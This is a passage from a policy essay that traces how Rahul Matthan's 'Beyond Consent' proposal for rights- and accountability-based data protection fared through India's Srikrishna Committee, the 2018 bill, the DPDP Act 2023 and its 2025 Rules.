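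Sunil Abraham, of the Centre for Internet and Society, compared Learned Intermediaries with three other kinds of intermediary in *Data Protection: We Can Innovate, Leapfrog* (2018), a column for the Deccan Herald. Account aggregators, part of India Stack, would pass a person's consent and data to companies such as insurers. Abraham thought they made consent easier to give but no easier to withdraw. The cybersecurity expert Na. Vijayashankar had proposed data trusts, which would hold people's data in escrow, explain privacy notices in plain language and earn money from the data on people's behalf. Abraham himself proposed consent brokers, which would compete for customers, stay independent of data controllers and manage each customer's consents. They could also ask companies to disclose or correct a customer's data.

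Only Matthan's intermediary examines what a company does with data after getting it. The other intermediaries mostly help people manage their consent, and he thinks consent cannot protect them. But a consent broker would be useful even under the Rights Model. A broker with thousands of customers could request their credit scores, compare them and notice that a lender was refusing members of one caste more often.

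### The Data Commissioner

Matthan would give one regulator, the Data Commissioner, most of the powers the model needs. The Commissioner would set and enforce standards of accountability and transparency, and update them at least once a year. If an auditor reported harmful processing or a person complained, the Commissioner would investigate, decide whether harm had occurred and order the controller to reverse it or pay compensation, up to the 5% ceiling. People could complain online.

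The Commissioner would have a lot of power for one office: writing the standards, investigating breaches and ruling on them. Matthan calls the Commissioner's role "primary adjudication", which implies an appeal, but he doesn't say who would hear it. He also doesn't say who would appoint the Commissioner, though the office would have to rule against government departments. He acknowledges that the regulator's design and accountability need more thought.

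Venkataraman and Patri report doubts at the roundtable that India's institutions were strong enough to enforce data rights. Participants wanted a regulator with technical expertise that was neither purely executive nor purely judicial. When Founding Fuel asked Matthan whether the necessary institutions existed, he replied, "We will have to make it." That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers a consent law, which would also need a regulator. But the Rights Model needs a more capable one, because deciding whether an algorithm harmed someone is much harder than checking whether a company obtained a signature.

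### The State as a data controller

Matthan would apply the same duties to public bodies as to companies. Most data protection laws exempt the police and security agencies from some rules, and he says these exemptions are mainly from the need for consent. Since his model doesn't require consent, he sees no need for a general exemption. The government would have to ensure that it caused no harm to people when it used their data for national security or to investigate crime. The statute would also forbid fishing expeditions, in which investigators search many people's data in the hope of finding something.

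The argument doesn't account for the rights that Matthan proposes in place of consent. A suspect could use the right to information to ask the police what they know and the right against processing to tell them to stop using it, so the police would need an exception to both. The duty to cause no harm also can't be absolute, because a successful fraud investigation damages the fraudster's finances and reputation. Matthan accepts that the State may need to breach data rights, for example when national security is threatened, but he provides a procedure only for broad investigations.

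For such investigations, the State would need prior approval from a special court, modelled on the US court set up under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The court would decide whether the investigation was justified, whether the data suited its purpose and whether the State was collecting more than it needed. It could also examine which agencies and outsiders would receive the data. The Data Commissioner might sit on the court, and could then have to hear complaints about investigations they had helped approve.

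Requiring judges to approve surveillance in advance would limit it, but the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a discouraging model. It meets in secret, usually hears only the government's side, and from 2006 repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An Indian version would need at least an independent lawyer to argue against the government's requests.

Matthan leaves two other questions about the State unanswered. A person who tells a company to stop processing their data can give up its service, but Matthan finds it unclear what should happen when someone makes the same request of the State and it uses the data to verify people's identities. He also asks how the law should treat a government that sells aggregated personal data. One could argue that nobody will look at any individual's data in the aggregate, but he doubts this will stay true.

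Penalising a government department is also difficult, because it has no turnover on which to base a fine. Venkataraman and Patri report that participants at the roundtable suggested taking a percentage of the department's budget, on top of the fines and compensation that other controllers pay. This would get a minister's attention, but taxpayers would fund the penalty, and a fined welfare department might have less to spend on the people whose data it had mishandled. Participants also proposed that controllers appoint a data privacy officer who would be personally liable for violations. Personal liability might work better in a department, provided the officer had the power to stop unlawful processing.

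## Turning the proposal into law: the Srikrishna Committee and after

The Srikrishna Committee cited "Beyond Consent" in its White Paper, published for consultation on 27 November 2017. One citation, in the chapter on consent, supports the point that consent works when there are few reasons to collect data and few uses for it. The committee then repeated the estimate that reading every privacy policy would have cost Americans $781 billion. It credited McDonald and Cranor but wrote that the cost would have "exceeded" that sum. That is Matthan's wording, so the committee probably found the figure in his paper.

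The committee asked the public whether consent should be the main ground for processing data, one ground among several, or no ground at all. It provisionally favoured making consent one of the grounds, because people want different things. One person buying a book online may be happy for the shop to track their purchases and tell them about new releases, while another may not. The committee also read the *Puttaswamy* judgment as giving people control over the use of their information, whereas Matthan had expected the ruling to leave his model largely intact.

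### What the White Paper took from the paper

The other citation is in the chapter on accountability. In European law, accountability mainly means that a controller must follow the rules and be able to show that it has. The committee called Matthan's proposal a "much more aggressive use" of the idea because it made controllers liable for harm.

The committee then worked out a compromise. A controller would write a policy for meeting the law's standards before it started processing data. If someone suffered harm, the controller would have to pay damages unless it could prove that it had a policy to prevent such harm and had followed it. The committee thought that people harmed by even a careful controller should have some recourse, perhaps through insurance.

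The committee considered strict liability for inherently risky processing, based on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a mill owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine although he had not been careless. Neither good procedures nor the consent of the person whose data was processed would necessarily be a defence. The committee provisionally concluded that in "certain well defined circumstances" controllers should be liable for harm without proof that they had broken any other duty.

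Other passages resemble the paper without citing it. The committee discussed damage to reputation, direct or indirect financial loss, and limits on the information, products or services available to a person. It raised joint and several liability for linked databases, and it recommended audits because algorithmic bias may become visible only after many people have suffered. Joint liability could just as easily have come from the GDPR. Restricted choice is a more distinctive harm, and the committee's wording is very close to Matthan's, so it probably came from him.

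### What Takshashila asked for

In Takshashila's reply of February 2018, Matthan and colleagues build on the 2017 paper but call their approach "ConsentPlus". The name recalls the "consent+" compromise from the September roundtable, but the February version gives accountability at least as much weight as consent. In answer to the committee's question about consent, they go further and say that accountability should be the primary means of protecting privacy. A controller could process data wherever its "legitimate interests" required it, and would be accountable for any resulting harm.

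They also conceded that a model without consent deprives people of "necessary autonomy and agency". To remedy this, they proposed letting people opt out of particular uses after collection, which is much the same as the right against processing in the 2017 paper.

They made a bigger retreat in the fallback they offered in case the committee insisted on defining personal data. It would split data into two classes. "Identified" data, which a person hands over when signing up for a service, would come with notice, consent and a full set of rights. "Identifiable" data would include whatever a company collects while the person uses the service, or picks up through sensors. For this data, the company would be accountable for harm, but people would have no right to see or correct it. The visitor whose conversation a smart speaker records would be worse off than under the 2017 paper, which gave that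 visitor the same rights as anyone else. Someone who can't find out what data a company holds will struggle to prove that the company harmed them.

Matthan and colleagues also dropped the threat of imprisonment for poor security, since they wanted no new criminal offences in the law. They were stricter about children, the one exception Matthan had said he would make. Companies could not process sensitive or identified data about children under 14 at all, and would need a parent's consent for older children. The companies would be liable for harm either way. Matthan and colleagues admitted they knew of no reliable way to check that a parent had consented, short of very burdensome measures such as video recordings. They also wanted exceptions for schools and children's hospitals, which could hardly operate under a ban.

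Like Matthan, the Harvard FXB Center for Health and Human Rights favoured accountability and thought notice and consent were likely to fail. It had gathered experts from Harvard and India to consider health data for *Responses to the White Paper of the Committee of Experts* (2018). The committee therefore heard the argument from more than one source, though this does not show that the Harvard group got it from Matthan.

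### Why the committee kept consent

The committee submitted its report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, and a draft bill on 27 July 2018. It agreed with much of Matthan's criticism of consent. As quoted in Business Today's *Srikrishna panel frowns at current consent-seeking practices for data processing* (2018), it called notice and consent on the internet "broken". People don't read consent forms, may not understand them if they do, and can't accept one use of their data while refusing another.

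But the committee also called consent "the bulwark on which data processing practices in the digital economy are founded", according to HuffPost. It saw the failures of consent as a reason to redesign it. A company would have to collect only the data it needed for its service, explain this clearly, and draw attention to harmful terms. It could not use pre-ticked boxes or make people accept everything or nothing. The regulator could publish model forms.

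These repairs mostly address consent fatigue and the lack of real choice, but do little about linked databases. For that problem, the committee proposed treating the consent form as a product. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer can't escape liability because the buyer wanted the car. Similarly, a company would be liable for harm from data processing even if the person had agreed to it.

This is very close to Matthan's central idea, though the committee may have found it elsewhere. The White Paper cites *Contract as a Thing*, a 1970 article in which the American legal scholar Arthur Leff argued that standard-form consumer contracts are more like goods than negotiated agreements.

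The committee also proposed a dashboard where people could track and change their consents, and a "data trust score" that auditors would give to large controllers, much like a credit score. Matthan's paper had suggested both a dashboard and published ratings. By February 2018, however, he and his colleagues were lukewarm about trust scores, which they feared would overburden the regulator. They also opposed a government-run dashboard and preferred open technical standards that would let controllers run their own.

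The committee renamed the data subject the "data principal" and the data controller the "data fiduciary". PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy* explains that the committee saw the relationship between a person and a service provider as fiduciary. Matthan had proposed a fiduciary duty in his April 2017 column, so he was pleased. But the duty in the bill was weaker, because a company could meet it without putting the person's interests above its own. It required fair and reasonable processing that respects the person's privacy, which is roughly what Matthan had suggested for lenders.

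### Did the bill break with consent?

In *Complexity will be the privacy law's undoing*, published in Mint that August, Matthan gave the user-centred design his "whole-hearted endorsement". But he objected that the committee had declined to adopt his solution to the failure of consent, and that its own solution might make consent fatigue worse. The worry is reasonable, because separate choices for separate uses, explicit consent for sensitive data and periodic renewal would each give people more to read and click.

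Abraham (2018), in *Lining up the data on the Srikrishna Privacy Draft Bill*, also thought the committee had rejected the call to replace consent with accountability. He described consent as the bill's "bedrock", with an exception for the functions of the State. The exception would have loosened the consent requirement for the State, the data controller people are least able to refuse to deal with.

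NewsClick's *Srikrishna Committee Report*, by contrast, welcomed the product idea as a departure from how online contracts usually work, because a company could be liable when the person had not fully known what they were agreeing to.

The case for a break rests on the report's product liability regime, but Matthan's and Abraham's reading fits the bill better. *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018* (2018) lists consent first among its grounds for processing and has separate sections on purpose limitation and collection limitation, both of which Matthan wanted to drop. It does not treat a consent form as a product, and it gives compensation only for harm that results from a violation of the law, so someone who had validly consented would still have to show what the company did wrong. The committee did not write the protection promised in the report into the bill, although a generous regulator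 might have come close to it by accepting an argument that the processing was unfair.

The bill even put some of the burden of consent on the data subject. Firstpost pointed out a clause under which people who withdrew their consent would bear "all legal consequences" of doing so. Some consequences are reasonable, since someone who cancels an order can't expect delivery, but wording this broad could discourage people from withdrawing consent, a right that is supposed to make consent meaningful.

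The bill defined harm more broadly than Matthan did, listing ten kinds, including mental injury, humiliation, discriminatory treatment and surveillance that the person did not reasonably expect. A patient distressed by a leak of their records would have a much better claim than under the 2017 paper. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, still objected that the bill was based on harm when it should have been based on rights, and wanted any infringement of privacy to count as a harm. That change would also have filled a gap in the Rights Model, under which a person gets no compensation if a company ignores their request to stop processing.

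The bill also made each controller involved in a harm liable for the full compensation, and let any that paid recover the others' shares from them. Matthan and colleagues had advised against joint liability five months earlier, so the committee stayed closer to his 2017 paper on this point than he did.

### From the bill to the Act

The government introduced a revised bill in December 2019, withdrew it in August 2022 and published a much shorter draft that November, which narrowed the definition of harm. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, objected that the new definition left out loss of reputation and discriminatory treatment, among other harms that the Srikrishna Committee had recommended including. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the DPDP Act) in August 2023 with no definition of harm.

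| | "Beyond Consent" (2017) | 2018 bill | DPDP Act (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for processing | No consent needed | Consent, or other grounds such as State functions, employment and "reasonable purposes" set by the regulator | Consent, or listed "legitimate uses" such as State benefits, medical emergencies and employment |
| Harm | Financial, reputational, manipulation of choice, discrimination | Ten kinds, including the loss of a job and unexpected surveillance | Not defined |
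| Compensation | For harm from breach of a data right, up to 5% of global turnover | For harm from any violation, with no fixed ceiling | None |
| Penalties | Around 5% of global turnover; prison possible for security failures | Up to ₹150 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; prison for some offences | Up to ₹2.5 billion; no prison |
| Audits | Compulsory for large or high-risk controllers, with tests for bias | Yearly for "significant" controllers | Periodic for "significant" controllers |
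| State exemptions | No general exemption; a special court approves broad investigations | For security and criminal investigations, if a law authorises the processing and it is necessary and proportionate | The government can exempt any State agency on grounds such as security or public order |

The Act relies on consent more heavily than the 2018 bill did. It has no general provision letting companies process data for their legitimate interests, and the regulator can't add reasonable purposes for which consent isn't needed. A private company can therefore usually process personal data only if the person has consented or has volunteered the data for a stated purpose. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and must cover only the data necessary for the stated purpose.

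Matthan's argument that people should not be able to sign away their statutory rights did survive. A controller is responsible for complying with the Act "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary", and any part of a consent that infringes the Act is invalid. In the Act's example, an insurance customer agrees to give up her right to complain to the regulator, and the waiver has no effect. But the statutory rights do not include fair treatment, and none of them leads to compensation.

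In the invented example from earlier, a lender refused loans to 2,000 creditworthy applicants from a disadvantaged caste because of a data broker's biased scores, which cost the applicants ₹24 million. Under the 2018 bill, they could have argued that the processing was unfair and claimed the whole sum from either the lender or the broker. The 5% ceiling in Matthan's design, which might have left them short, would not have applied. Under the Act they would get nothing. The Data Protection Board, the new regulator, could fine the firms if it found a breach, but the money would go to the government. The applicants would also risk a penalty of up to ₹10,000 each if the Board thought their complaint frivolous.

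The Act's cap on fines favours the largest companies. Its maximum of ₹2.5 billion equals Matthan's benchmark of 5% of turnover for a company with a turnover of ₹50 billion. Any larger company would face a lower maximum under the Act than under his benchmark, and for a global technology firm the difference would be very large.

The Act also weakens the limits on the State. The 2018 bill would have exempted security agencies from most of its rules only if a law passed by Parliament authorised the processing and the processing was necessary and proportionate. The Act lets the government exempt an agency by notification and sets no proportionality test for doing so. Neither the bill nor the Act includes anything like Matthan's special court.

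### The rules and what is in force

The government issued the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules in November 2025. A company must give people a notice that they can understand without reading its other terms, listing each item of data it wants and the purpose of each use. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. A controller must tell affected people about any data breach, however small, without delay and send the Board a detailed report within 72 hours, the deadline that Matthan and colleagues had called unrealistic.

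Controllers that the government designates as significant must have an audit and a data protection risk assessment every 12 months. They must also check that their algorithmic software is not likely to endanger people's rights. These requirements are the closest Indian law has come to a Learned Intermediary, but they fall well short of one. Companies check their own algorithms, and because the Act contains no right to fair treatment, a lender could argue that a biased credit model endangers none of the rights it must protect.

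The rules also provide for consent managers, registered companies through which people can give, review and withdraw their consents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces them to the dashboard in the Srikrishna report. They also resemble the consent brokers that Abraham proposed in 2018. A consent manager must act in a fiduciary capacity towards the people who use it. The Act calls every controller a "data fiduciary" but places no such duty on controllers, so a company that manages people's consents has a stricter obligation than one that uses their data.

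Little of this binds companies yet. Under the timetable the government published with the rules, the provisions setting up the Board took effect in November 2025, and those on registering consent managers took effect a year later. The duties of controllers, the rights of data subjects and most of the Board's powers take effect in May 2027. In December 2026, companies are still subject to the 2011 rules that Matthan criticised, and to an older section of the Information Technology Act that provides compensation when a company's negligent security causes a loss. The DPDP Act will repeal that section in May 2027, leaving India with less statutory compensation for the misuse of data than it had when Matthan wrote his paper.

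### Matthan's later views

Matthan has changed his position more on liability than on consent. By February 2018 he had given up strict and joint liability, but he still did not want consent to be the main ground for processing. His 2023 book *The Third Way* is about India's practice of building regulation into shared digital systems, including those that carry people's consents from one institution to another. The book develops his 2017 hope that India Stack would let people switch off particular uses of their data. In it he is also more sympathetic to consent as a tool, at least where software makes it specific and easy to withdraw.

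Matthan does not seem to have concluded that consent is enough. In his 2025 column on mind-reading AI, he describes his confidence in notice and consent as something he felt when he first worked on a data protection law. When a device records a person's brain signals, that person can hardly know what an algorithm will later infer from them. He raised the same problem in 2017 about fitness trackers and food purchases.
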